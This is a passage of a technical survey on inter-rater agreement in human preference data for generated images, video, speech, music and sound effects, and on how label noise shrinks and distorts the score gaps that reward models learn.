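Xu and colleagues chose 466 prompts for the test set whose annotators had agreed more closely with the researchers. This probably made the test labels cleaner, but it also means that a reward model's accuracy on this test measures how well it predicts those annotators' judgments rather than an average annotator's.

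### Similar pictures divide raters

The second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPDv2) shows how much the choice of pairs can change the result. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers for it. Applicants ranked 300 groups of pictures, and the checkers compared the applicants' top choices with their own. The team hired 61% of applicants, including some who had often disagreed with the checkers but could explain why. *Human Preference Score v2* describes the labellers as average annotators without special training in art.

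Ten labellers ranked each of the 400 groups in the test set, which gave 153,000 comparisons. Agreement varied widely with the generators that had made the two pictures:

| Sources of the two pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAFITE | 88.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and VQGAN+CLIP | 85.4% |
| DALL-E 2 and a real photograph | 67.3% |
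| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |

The same labellers followed the same instructions throughout, so the range of more than 30 points in their agreement comes from differences in the pictures. Wu and colleagues found that labellers agreed less when comparing pictures from generators of similar quality, whether both generators were good or both were poor.

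Agreement averages 78% over all 45 combinations, but that overstates agreement on the training data. All the generated pictures in the training set came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL-E 2 and CogView2. In the test set, agreement on the six pairings of these generators ranged from 62.1% to 66.0% and averaged 65%, almost the same as between ImageReward's annotators. The training set supplied 645,090 of the 798,090 comparisons in HPDv2, and only one person labelled each group of pictures in it. Most HPDv2 labels are therefore single opinions, many of them on pairs that a second labeller would have judged differently about a third of the time.

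### A pair that split 25 people

Such a label can hide disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices made by users of a web application. The prompt asked for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. They showed the two pictures to 25 people of different ages and genders and asked which was better, considering both its looks and its fit to the prompt. Eighteen chose the left picture and seven chose the right one, which Pick-a-Pic records as the winner.

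The 25 voters form 300 pairs, and the two voters in a pair chose the same picture in 174 of them, or 58%. That is slightly below the rates for close competitors in HPDv2. The majority's share is 72%, but with only 25 votes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 86%. The wider public would probably prefer the left picture too, though perhaps only narrowly.

Suppose the true share of people who prefer the left-hand picture is 72%. A single rater would then pick the right-hand picture 28% of the time, the majority of three raters would pick it 19% of the time, and the majority of nine about 8% of the time. A larger panel is therefore more likely to identify the popular picture, but if the data set stores only the winner, this pair looks the same as one on which everybody agreed.

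Zhang and colleagues attribute the split to differences in taste. That is plausible for a fantasy portrait, though a near-tie between the two images could have produced the same votes. They also picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often Pick-a-Pic's labels match the minority's choice.

### Why HPDv3 reports more consensus

A later version of the data set, HPDv3, appears to have much more consistent labels. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report an average "convergence" of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2, and credit the improvement to how they built the data set. In the parts that the team annotated, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Another part consists of choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had already made.

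Ma and colleagues define convergence only as an assessment of the agreement among annotators, and give no formula. It must either be a different measure from the agreement rate that Wu and colleagues reported for the HPDv2 test set or describe a different sample of pairs, because their rate was at least 61.6% for every combination of generators. The 76.5% is therefore not comparable with the agreement rates from other studies.

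The paper also gives two selection thresholds. The 90% threshold is for agreement on the annotated pairs in HPDv3. Ma and colleagues used a 95% threshold on a "confidence" score to choose which of those pairs to use in training their reward model, HPSv3. Average convergence could not be 76.5% if every pair had reached 90% on the same measure, so they must have calculated the average before filtering or measured something else.

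Confidence also isn't simply the winning picture's share of the votes. The supplement to *HPSv3* describes one example in which 8 of 9 people gave the same answer and the confidence was 0.98. In another, 18 of 19 people (94.7%) agreed, yet the confidence was only 0.95. The first value happens to match one minus the chance of getting eight or more heads in nine coin tosses, which is about 2%. The same calculation would give more than 0.999 for the second example. The supplement also lists ability scores for a few of the raters, which may enter the confidence calculation. In the second example, the fastest rater answered in less than a second, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt and compare two pictures.

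Better raters are one possible reason for the higher convergence. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, with a convergence of 80%, and new annotators had to give the artists' answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass this test 0.6% of the time, someone who agrees with the artists on 65% of pairs would pass 12% of the time, and someone who agrees on 80% would pass 63% of the time. The test therefore removes nearly all guessers, but it also removes many attentive people whose taste differs from the artists'. The remaining annotators will agree more with one another partly because the test selected for similar taste.

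Agreement may also be higher in HPDv3 because its pairs are easier to judge. It includes pictures from both newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and old ones such as GLIDE and VQ-Diffusion, along with nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs. In HPDv2, changing the generators moved agreement by nearly twice the 16.6-point gap between the two convergence figures. Results from the earlier reward model HPSv2 are some evidence against this explanation, since it picked the preferred picture in 83.3% of HPDv2's test pairs but only 65.3% of HPDv3's. But HPSv2 had never trained on pictures from the newer generators, so it may have failed on pairs that people found easy.

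Filtering out the pairs on which people differ also raises agreement. The cat-girl portraits, at 72%, would fail a 90% threshold. *TIT-Score* (2025), which tests pictures made from long prompts, uses a milder rule. Fifteen annotators choose the left picture, the right picture or a tie. If there is no strong consensus, a picture can still win with 75% of the votes that aren't ties, as long as there are at least eight such votes. With eight, a 6–2 split is enough, and random voting would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. With fifteen, the winner needs twelve votes, and random voting would produce a winner 3.5% of the time. Filtering with small panels therefore keeps some near-ties that look like clear wins.

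Ma and colleagues don't separate these effects, though they could have done so in part by asking their screened annotators to judge HPDv2's test pairs. The 76.5% figure depends on both the pairs and the annotators they used, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to pairs from two equally strong generators.

### Checkable requirements and preferences

Raters agree more when they check a picture against a stated requirement. In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), five annotators made 400 such checks, 40 in each of ten categories. For each one, they saw a prompt, a picture and one requirement, and answered yes or no.

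| Requirement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Requested style | 96% |
| Attributes, including number, colour, size and shape | 93% |
| Layout | 92% |
| World knowledge | 91% |
| Actions | 91% |
| Relationships between things | 89% |
| Combinations of concepts | 88% |
| Written text | 88% |
| Grammar, including negation and pronouns | 86% |
| Logical reasoning | 85% |

The annotators agreed most about style, but they were judging whether a picture had the style that the prompt requested. A person can recognise a watercolour without liking it, so this agreement doesn't mean that people share the same taste. The study has no category for appeal and no separate figure for counting objects. With 40 checks in each category, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The gap between style and logical reasoning is larger and makes sense because the annotators must interpret a scene before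 judging whether it shows a cause or a contrast.

Overall agreement was 92%. Wang and colleagues don't give a kappa for the annotators, but their comparison of an AI judge with the annotators' majority implies that chance agreement was close to 50%. That puts the annotators' kappa at about 0.84, far above the 0.31 for ImageReward's annotators.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues reverse 10% of preferences at random, a rate they consider roughly typical of human disagreement about pictures. Two raters who each made independent mistakes at that rate would still agree 82% of the time. That level of agreement is realistic for pairs with a clear winner but too optimistic for close ones, where measured agreement is nearer 65%.

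*NegT2IBench* (2026) also used checkable statements, on a larger scale. Thirty-six annotators labelled 600 pictures, three to each picture. All three agreed on 84.9% of the statements, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.72. For statements that something was absent, all three agreed on 70.2%, and kappa was 0.60. So people can still disagree on a factual question if its wording is hard to apply to a picture.

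*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports a similar result for comparing how well two pictures fit a prompt. Each of 900 examples paired a picture that matched the prompt with one that didn't but looked more typical of its subject. Annotators could choose either picture or declare a tie. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.68, with individual pairs ranging from 0.41 to 0.87. The researchers designed the examples to have a right answer, so the lowest value suggests that at least one annotator applied the instructions differently.

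Agreement on preferences can reach the same level when the pictures differ enough. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), people compared pictures made from ideas written by different language models, but didn't see the text itself. Three people judged each of 160 pairs, and all three agreed on 73.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. The majority's choice also matched a separate ranking of the written ideas in 142 of the 147 pairs where both had a clear winner. The ideas probably differed a lot in quality, which would have made the choice between pictures easy.

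### Video

Video raters have to judge motion and changes over time as well as the look of each frame. The best-known warning about video ratings comes from *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired 20 raters, mostly graduate students, to score videos from 1 to 3 on five aspects. They trained the raters, then measured agreement in two trials.

| Aspect | First trial, 30 videos: matching scores | Kappa | Second trial, 100 videos: matching scores | Kappa |
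|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 73% | 0.37 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Consistency over time | 71% | 0.41 | 70% | 0.56 |
| Amount of motion | 72% | 0.41 | 91% | 0.57 |
| Fit to the prompt | 68% | 0.49 | 57% | 0.13 |
| Factual consistency | 63% | 0.27 | 73% | −0.09 |

The kappa for visual quality was only 0.09, although the share of matching scores rose between the trials. This can happen when most items receive the same answer. If the share of matching scores is the ordinary agreement rate, the two figures imply that raters would have matched 77% of the time by chance, as they would if about 87% of the scores were the same number. The raters may therefore have been reasonably consistent in scoring a batch of videos that differed little. The same explanation fits factual consistency, but the kappa there was below zero, so the trial gives no evidence that raters could tell good videos from bad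 on that measure.

For fit to the prompt, by contrast, both the share of matching scores and kappa fell. Chance alone would produce only about 51% agreement, so raters disagreed substantially about something they should have been able to check. He and colleagues considered agreement good enough to go ahead, citing kappa and alpha values around 0.4 or 0.5. Values in the first trial were fairly close to that, but in the second trial three of the five aspects had values of about 0.2 or lower.

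The raters then scored 33,600 videos. Each rater scored between 1,000 and 2,000, or about one rater per video. Spot checks found that several raters were too lenient, and the team corrected them during the work. Because each video had a single score, any leniency the checks missed remained in the data.

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a successor project, reports far better agreement. The project trained 15 annotators to score videos from 1 to 5 on three aspects. In two trials, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92 and 0.91 for visual quality, 0.83 and 0.78 for fit to the prompt, and 0.83 and 0.81 for physical plausibility. However, each trial had only 30 videos. The project also drew its videos from more than 20 early and recent generators and balanced them across four levels of quality. This wide range makes a high alpha easier to reach, just as a narrow range may have lowered kappa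 in the earlier study, so the better agreement may be due as much to the choice of videos as to the training.

These figures also describe the annotators' scores before further processing. He and colleagues had a language model score the videos using sample frames and the annotators' comments. When the model's score differed from the annotator's by two points, they replaced the annotator's score with the average of the two. This affected about 14% of a sample of 14,853 scores.

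Two studies from 2026 gave quite different results for comparisons between videos. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 ± 0.03 on 1,000 pairs drawn at random from a set of 64,390. The two videos in a pair shared the same prompt or starting image and differed only in their random seed, so large gaps in quality between generators can't explain the result. The researchers repeated the annotators' training until agreement stopped changing, mixed in test pairs to check attention, and discarded all the work of anyone who failed. Because this training teaches people to apply a common standard, the kappa measures how well they learned it, and viewers who had never seen the instructions might agree less.

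*MSBench* (2026), a test of videos made up of several shots, found a kappa of only 0.36 among three annotators who compared the same 30 pairs of videos and could call a tie. Two annotators agreed 63.3% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 77.0% of the time when cases where either called a tie were left out. Much of the disagreement was therefore between one person who picked a winner and another who called a tie, which matters less for training than two people picking opposite winners. Both percentages are rough because they come from only 30 pairs.

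### Technical quality and beauty

The ratings of single videos in *MSBench* support the common assumption that raters agree more about technical faults than about beauty. Five people scored each video on several qualities, and their average score was least reliable for aesthetics, with an ICC of 0.68, followed by background consistency, at 0.76. *MSBench* attributes both results to personal taste, though the ICC for aesthetics would also be low if the videos were about equally attractive. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the two ICCs correspond to about 0.30 and 0.39 for a single rater. Most of the variation in one person's scores for beauty would therefore come from something other than differences between the videos.

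*Loupe* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI judge. Five people compared each of 300 pairs of videos, and the judge matched their majority on 90.0% of pairs for visual correctness but only 80.3% for aesthetics. This is indirect evidence of how consistently people judge, because the AI may be worse at assessing aesthetics. But if the five people often split 3 to 2 on aesthetics, their majority would depend partly on chance, and no judge could match it reliably.

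Even judgments of technical quality depend partly on personal standards. Annotators may all notice the same distorted hand but disagree about whether it spoils the video. *TasteRoute* (2026) separates whether a video is acceptable from which video a person likes best. An acceptable video must have readable text, smooth motion and realistic subjects, and must follow the prompt. The paper keeps each annotator's verdict on acceptability separate, so a video that one person rejects can still appear in another person's ranking.

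Judgements of beauty also affect generators before preference training starts. Wu and colleagues describe an aesthetic predictor that helped select the training data for Stable Diffusion. It was trained on people's ratings of generated pictures and of photographs in a collection called AVA. Ma and colleagues found that an open-source predictor of this type strongly favoured oil paintings, and they retrained it on 20,000 newly annotated pictures before using it to choose photographs for HPDv3. A generator can therefore pick up one group's taste from its training pictures and later another group's from its preference data.

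## How consistently people judge generated speech, music and sound

Raters can look back and forth between two pictures, but they have to hear two sound clips one after the other, so they compare the second clip with their memory of the first. They also can't hurry through either clip. In a 2026 experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, people took an average of 136 seconds to judge a pair of spoken answers, compared with 79 seconds for the same answers in writing. At that speed, collecting nine opinions on each of 10,000 spoken pairs would take raters 3,400 hours.

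Replaying a clip helps listeners remember it, but they went back to the first clip after hearing the second in only 23% of trials. Judging items in sequence also gives the second a small advantage. Developers can avoid this with pictures and short texts by showing both at once, but sound clips have to be played one after the other.

### The same answers, heard and read

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with two replies, from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They recruited two groups of 53 people in the United States, one to read the replies and the other to hear them in a synthetic voice. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had about nine ratings per reply for both text and audio.

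The researchers checked the recordings by hand and replaced any with mispronunciations or audible faults, so that people would judge the answers rather than the voice. The results therefore show how consistently people judge what a voice says. Judgements of how natural it sounds could be more or less consistent.

| Measure | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, one rater | 0.312 | 0.241 |
| ICC, average of about nine raters | 0.806 | 0.738 |
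| Krippendorff's alpha, ratings from 1 to 100 | 0.315 | 0.228 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, preferences with a tie between A and B | 0.157 | 0.217 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, preferences as unordered labels | 0.010 | 0.031 |

None of the differences between listeners and readers is statistically significant. If the single-rater figures are accurate, ratings would have to be averaged over 9 listeners or 13 readers to reach a reliability of 0.80. The values in the last row are near zero mostly because the order of the replies varied, not because raters disagreed completely.

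Listeners were about as consistent as readers, but the two groups often preferred different replies. They gave the same reply the higher average rating on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of this mismatch must be noise. If the groups had identical opinions, and the panels measured the difference between two replies as reliably as they measured the replies themselves, the groups would favor the same reply on about 78% of prompts. The panels probably measured differences less reliably, because an intraclass correlation (ICC) also reflects differences between prompts, and two replies to one prompt are often close. On the prompts where an AI judge rated the two replies most similar, one person's ratings favored the same reply as the full panel's only about half the time.

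Noise doesn't seem to explain the whole mismatch. Hearing the replies instead of reading them shifted preferences more on some prompts than on others, and the variation was larger than chance would produce. The preferred reply changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that make sense only after the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the self-contained ones. In their written reasons, listeners more often mentioned the user and whether the answer would help, while readers more often mentioned detail. When developers make spoken preference data by having a synthesiser read out a text data set, the original labels may therefore not match what listeners would choose.

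Listeners also preferred one reply over the other on smaller differences than readers did. The median gap between their two ratings was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who converts ratings into preferences and counts gaps under 30 points as ties would therefore discard more than half of the listeners' preferences, but fewer than half of the readers'.

In follow-up tests on 30 prompts, a more expressive voice brought listeners closer to readers in this respect, though the effect wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another follow-up, about twenty people heard the earlier conversation, all in one voice, before rating the replies, and the single-rater ICC fell to 0.032. Broukhim and colleagues attribute the fall to a subgroup who hardly distinguished between replies, so a few such people can make a small panel unreliable.

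### The naturalness of speech

For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of which clip sounded more natural in 99,000 pairs from six text-to-speech models. They hired 69 professional annotators in China, trained them and told them to use headphones. Annotators could call one clip slightly or much more natural, or declare a tie. Two people judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. The pairs received 2.49 votes on average, so the first two annotators must have disagreed on about half of them.

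Two annotators gave the same answer 50.7% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 69.0% of the time when Zhang and colleagues removed ties. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38, slightly higher than for ImageReward's annotators. Agreement also varied with the language and style of the speech:

| Speech | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Chinese | 55.5% | 74.4% |
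| Ordinary English | 54.9% | 61.7% |
| Expressive Chinese | 49.5% | 73.0% |
| Expressive English | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Expressive, mixing both languages | 36.3% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on English to the annotators, who were mostly native Mandarin speakers. That may be part of the reason, but the gap between the two languages nearly disappears when ties are counted. Annotators may often have agreed that two English clips were equally natural, and had little basis for choosing when they did pick one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the models' English may be better than their Chinese, which would make differences between English clips harder to hear. Having native English speakers judge the same pairs would help separate the two explanations.

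Annotators were told to disregard minor errors in individual words, but they still tended to prefer a clip that was much easier to understand than the other, which could hide differences in naturalness. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose word error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points, which cut the preference data from 79,000 pairs to 44,000. Some of the discarded votes were probably consistent, but they reflected which clip's words were more accurate rather than which clip sounded more human.

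One 1,000-pair test set includes only pairs on which every annotator picked the same winner. *AudioJudge* (2025), which tests AI judges of speech, uses only pairs whose mean opinion scores differ by more than a full point, because naturalness is so subjective. This filtering gives both tests cleaner labels, but a model's accuracy on them can't be compared with the 69% agreement between people, which includes the hard cases.

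In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared two Japanese or two Spanish versions of an English utterance. They chose the better version overall, with no ties allowed, and then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. Among comparisons with the standard three raters, 340 of 578 in Japanese and 275 of 584 in Spanish were unanimous. The rest split two to one, so only one of the three possible pairs of raters agreed. Overall, two raters agreed about 73% of the time on Japanese and 65% on Spanish. With this many comparisons, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from differences in either the raters or the clips.

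*GSRM* (2026) treats the consistency between human raters' judgments of naturalness as the best an automatic judge could be expected to achieve. Its six values for that consistency range from 0.30 to 0.53, so this upper limit is fairly low.

### What happens when researchers repeat a listening test

Individual ratings of speech vary a lot, but averages over many clips and listeners are much steadier. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) ran the same online test on five separate days, each time with about 89 new raters, who scored noisy recordings and the output of four noise-removal systems. The average scores of these five conditions had a correlation of 0.994 between runs. The rank correlation was 0.94, so the order must have changed between some of the runs. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.90.

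Some panels were more generous than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs was 0.72 for the mean opinion scores, but it rose to 0.91 when the researchers subtracted each panel's score for the untreated noisy speech.

In a larger replication at Google, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023, *MOS vs. AB*) repeated 113 listening tests of synthetic speech from the previous year, using the same questions and clips. Each test had about 1,000 clips with one rating each. In some tests, listeners scored clips from one system, and in others they compared clips from two systems.

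| Result compared between the original and repeated tests | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A system's mean opinion score | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| Average preference in a direct comparison | 0.975 | 0.809 |
| Difference between two systems' mean opinion scores | 0.835 | 0.596 |

Direct comparisons were more reproducible than differences between separate scores, although the uncertainty ranges for the two rank correlations overlap. Most comparisons were between systems of similar quality, so even a small error in either score could change which system seemed better. When Camp and colleagues paired systems at random, which gave larger differences in quality, the correlation for score differences rose to 0.945.

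The repeated tests also showed that the usual margins of error are too narrow. A system's mean opinion score changed by 0.068 points on average, while the standard calculation predicted 0.024. That calculation treats every rating as independent, but each listener rates many clips and is lenient or harsh on all of them. Because the change was 2.8 times as large as predicted, 1,000 ratings were only as informative as about 125 independent ones. Direct comparisons lost less information, with an observed change of 0.050 and a predicted change of 0.029. Treating each listener's ratings as a group brought the predictions close to the observed changes.

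The number of people therefore matters as well as the number of votes. Camp and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that recommended at least 30 listeners and 150 judgements for a listening test. A preference data set can have many votes from a fairly small group. The SpeechJudge annotators, for example, gave about 3,600 votes each on average.

Scores are less stable over longer periods. Camp and colleagues found no general drift during the year they studied, but they report that old voices scored lower when tests from the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running speech synthesis contest, were repeated. The drop was especially large when the repeat included newer, better voices, as expected from range-equalising bias, although the systems stayed in the same order. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) therefore warns against comparing mean opinion scores from different papers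 or separate listening tests.

A system's average rating can be steady even when the labels on its individual clips are unreliable. *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 and an ICC of 0.68, which look much better than the single-rater figures for spoken answers. But most of its 4,326 clips had only one rating, so the researchers grouped the clips by the system or person that produced them. The figures therefore show that listeners agree fairly well on which of more than 50 voices, including real ones, sound good, but not whether two people would agree about a particular recording.

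*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021) reports the same problem in an automatic predictor of ratings. The predictions closely matched people's scores for whole systems but only moderately matched their scores for individual recordings, because listeners' ratings varied so much. Preference training uses comparisons of individual recordings. Often both recordings come from the same system, and then differences between systems can't help predict which one people will prefer.

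### Music

In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. They compared 12 music generators with one another and with recordings by human musicians. Each prompt was a set of three tags for genre, instrument or mood. For each of 100 prompts, they paired every source's clip with every other source's, which gave 7,800 pairs. In separate questions, participants chose the clip they preferred and the clip that fitted the tags better.

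The 15,600 answers amount to one vote per pair on each question, so the survey can rank the generators but can't measure whether two people agree about the same pair.

The ranking does give a rough lower limit on agreement. Grötschla and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and gave the best generator, Suno v3.5, a strength of 1.18 and the worst, AudioLDM 2 Large, −1.37. Suno v3.5 should therefore win about 93% of votes against AudioLDM 2 Large, but only 56% against its predecessor, Suno v3. If votes depended only on these strengths, two listeners would agree about 59% of the time, averaged over all pairs of generators. Actual agreement is probably higher, because clips from the same generator also vary in quality and listeners can respond to that.

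The survey used only 10-second instrumental clips, taken from the most energetic passage when a track was longer. Participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services. Older listeners, or people hearing a whole song with vocals, might rank the generators differently.

For *CMI-RewardBench*, a test of music reward models, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. The benchmark includes votes from more than one person on some pairs. Annotators voted separately on musicality and on how well each clip followed the prompt, which could include a description, lyrics and a reference recording. The two votes usually favoured the same clip.

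On 492 pairs with votes from at least two people, agreement was 72.4% for musicality (alpha 0.447) and 69.1% for following the prompt (alpha 0.382). With images, by contrast, people usually agree more about whether an image meets a stated requirement than about which image they prefer. Ma and colleagues suggest that musicality is more intuitive to judge and takes less specialised knowledge. Whether a clip follows the prompt may also be harder to judge when the prompt combines lyrics, a described style and a reference recording, since the clip can follow one and ignore another.

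The researchers then had all 500 pairs in the test set labelled again. The new labels matched the original ones 75.2% of the time for musicality and 75.0% for following the prompt, with an alpha of about 0.50 for both. The paper gives the number of relabellers as three in one place and four in another. Its confidence intervals, about 71% to 79%, are the width expected from 500 comparisons, so each pair probably received one new label or one combined verdict. The increase for musicality could be due to chance.

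The 23 generators in CMI-RewardBench range from early research models to several versions of Suno, so agreement would probably be lower on pairs from similar generators, as it is for pictures. The median clip lasted 30 seconds, but the median listening time was 13.5 seconds, and annotators usually decided before the end. That may be long enough to notice bad singing or a muddy recording, but it wouldn't be long enough to hear whether a song develops, so the labels are probably most informative about openings.

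Other music data also contain many close calls. In *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined 2,515 comparisons from the MusicPref data set. Listeners had called a tie on 19% for musicality and 25% for fidelity. On the rest, the researchers tested a predictor trained on ratings from 158 other people. Its best score matched the MusicPref listeners' choice of the more musical clip 62.3% of the time. The mismatch could come from disagreement between the two groups, the predictor's errors or the different questions the groups answered.

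### Sound effects

Sound-effect generators produce sounds such as barking dogs and car horns, often several in one clip. In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) collected human feedback on 2,763 such clips. Annotators judged whether a clip contained both sounds in its prompt, or whether three sounds came in the right order. They answered yes or no, or skipped clips they found ambiguous.

Liao and colleagues used yes-or-no answers to make the labels less subjective and more consistent. This was reasonable to expect, since people agree well on similar checks of pictures, but the paper doesn't report whether it worked. Each training clip seems to have received one answer. Two people labelled the test sets, which had 120 clips for each question, but the paper doesn't report how well the two agreed.

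Annotators skipped 15.5% of clips when asked whether both sounds were present, but only 2.8% when asked about their order, which suggests that the first question was harder. A faint rustle behind barking dogs, for example, may be harder to identify than sounds in the wrong order. Skipping will also have made the remaining labels more consistent, since it removed clips that people found doubtful.

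Forty listeners rated the tuned generator's clips on a five-point scale, and their average scores had margins of error below 0.1. These margins don't measure how often two listeners would give the same clip the same label.

### Comparing speech, music and sound effects

There is much less research on audio preferences than these data sets might suggest. In their 2025 review, Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Many of those from before 2021 dealt with recognising emotions rather than generating sound. These figures cover only the search results, not all audio research, and the review will have missed some work. The search left out the word "speech" because it brought in too many irrelevant papers, and it covered only the more heavily cited preprints. One person decided which papers qualified. The search took place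 in March 2025, too early to include SpeechJudge, SpeechCritic and CMI-RewardBench.

The later experiment on spoken answers also gives some reason to doubt the review's claim that people compare outputs more consistently than they score them, since listeners' ratings had a higher alpha than their preferences. It wasn't a fair test, because the ratings could also reflect differences between prompts, while each preference was between two replies to the same prompt. Still, developers can't assume the claim holds for audio.

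The closest thing to a common measure is how often two people choose the same clip when ties are excluded or not allowed:

| What people judged | Agreement rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of ordinary Chinese speech | 74% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Naturalness of ordinary English speech | 62% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Japanese versions of English speech | 73% | *SpeechCritic* |
| Spanish versions of English speech | 65% | *SpeechCritic* |
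| Musicality | 72% | Ma and colleagues |
| Music following a prompt | 69% | Ma and colleagues |
| Sound effects matching a prompt | Not reported | Liao and colleagues |

These figures don't show whether people agree more about speech or about music. Agreement differs by 12 points between the two languages in SpeechJudge, which is more than the difference between typical results for speech and music. The music votes that Cideron and colleagues collected from users had a 60% agreement rate, which would put music below every kind of speech in the table, while the CMI-RewardBench figure would put it near the top. Users without instructions who compare clips from similar generators could easily agree less than trained annotators who compare good generators with bad ones. Sound effects can't be ranked without an agreement figure, although people might well agree more about whether a sound is present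 than about questions of taste.

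## What rater disagreement does to a reward model

Two people comparing similar pictures or clips often agree only 60% to 75% of the time, and many preference data sets keep a single vote per pair. A reward model therefore trains on many labels that another rater would have reversed. How much this harms the model depends more on which pairs have these labels than on how many there are.

### Labels reversed at random

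In the simplest case, raters slip equally often on every pair. Suppose that a share p of them prefers picture A to picture B, and that each rater records the wrong choice with probability e. Votes for A then come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip:

recorded share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If p is 0.80 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

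recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random flips therefore shrink A's lead, but they can't turn it into a deficit while e is below one half.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the log-odds of the vote share, log(p/(1 − p)). In this example, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The smaller lead also takes more votes to detect. The margin of error on a share estimated from n votes is about 1/√n, so a lead of 0.30 over an even split exceeds it after about 11 votes, while a lead of 0.18 takes about 31. The number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is a factor of 2.8 here. A reward model pools votes across many similar pairs, but the number of votes needed to train it grows by much the same factor.

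| Share of labels flipped | Recorded share when 80% prefer A | Score gap | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap in a near-tie shrinks to about 60% of its original size. The recorded share of votes for the winner can never exceed 80%, so no gap can exceed 1.39, however obvious the winner. If 99% of raters prefer A, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. The reward model will still rank a badly broken picture below a slightly weak one, but by much less than it should.

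Flipped votes also make the score gaps inconsistent. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 94% should then prefer A to C. If 20% of votes are flipped, the recorded shares become 68%, 68% and 76%. These shares imply a score gap of 1.18 between A and C, but the two smaller gaps add up to 1.51. No three scores fit all three shares exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them.

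### Errors that depend on the pair

Real labelling errors are not spread evenly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the chance of a correct label as depending on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the two outputs. The HPDv2 labels show the effect of that difference, with labellers agreeing on 93% of pairs from very unequal generators but only about 65% of pairs from similar ones. Lower agreement on similar pairs does no harm by itself, because the Bradley–Terry formula already implies split votes when two scores are close.

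Rater errors become a problem when their rate depends on something other than quality. Raters might record the wrong choice on 5% of pairs with short prompts but 35% of pairs with long ones, because they don't read to the end. If 80% prefer the better picture in both cases, the recorded shares are 77% and 59%, and the score gaps are 1.21 and 0.36. The reward model wrongly learns that good and bad pictures differ much less when the prompt is long.

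Researchers call this instance-dependent noise. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give each item x its own error probability ρ(x) and split the expected training loss into two parts:

expected loss = (1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the true label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label

Where ρ(x) is above one half, most labels are wrong, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the wrong answer. An average error rate can hide such items. If raters mislabel every pair 20% of the time, the model can still learn the correct order for every pair. If they mislabel a third of the pairs 60% of the time and the rest never, the average error rate is still 20%, but the model learns the wrong order for that third.

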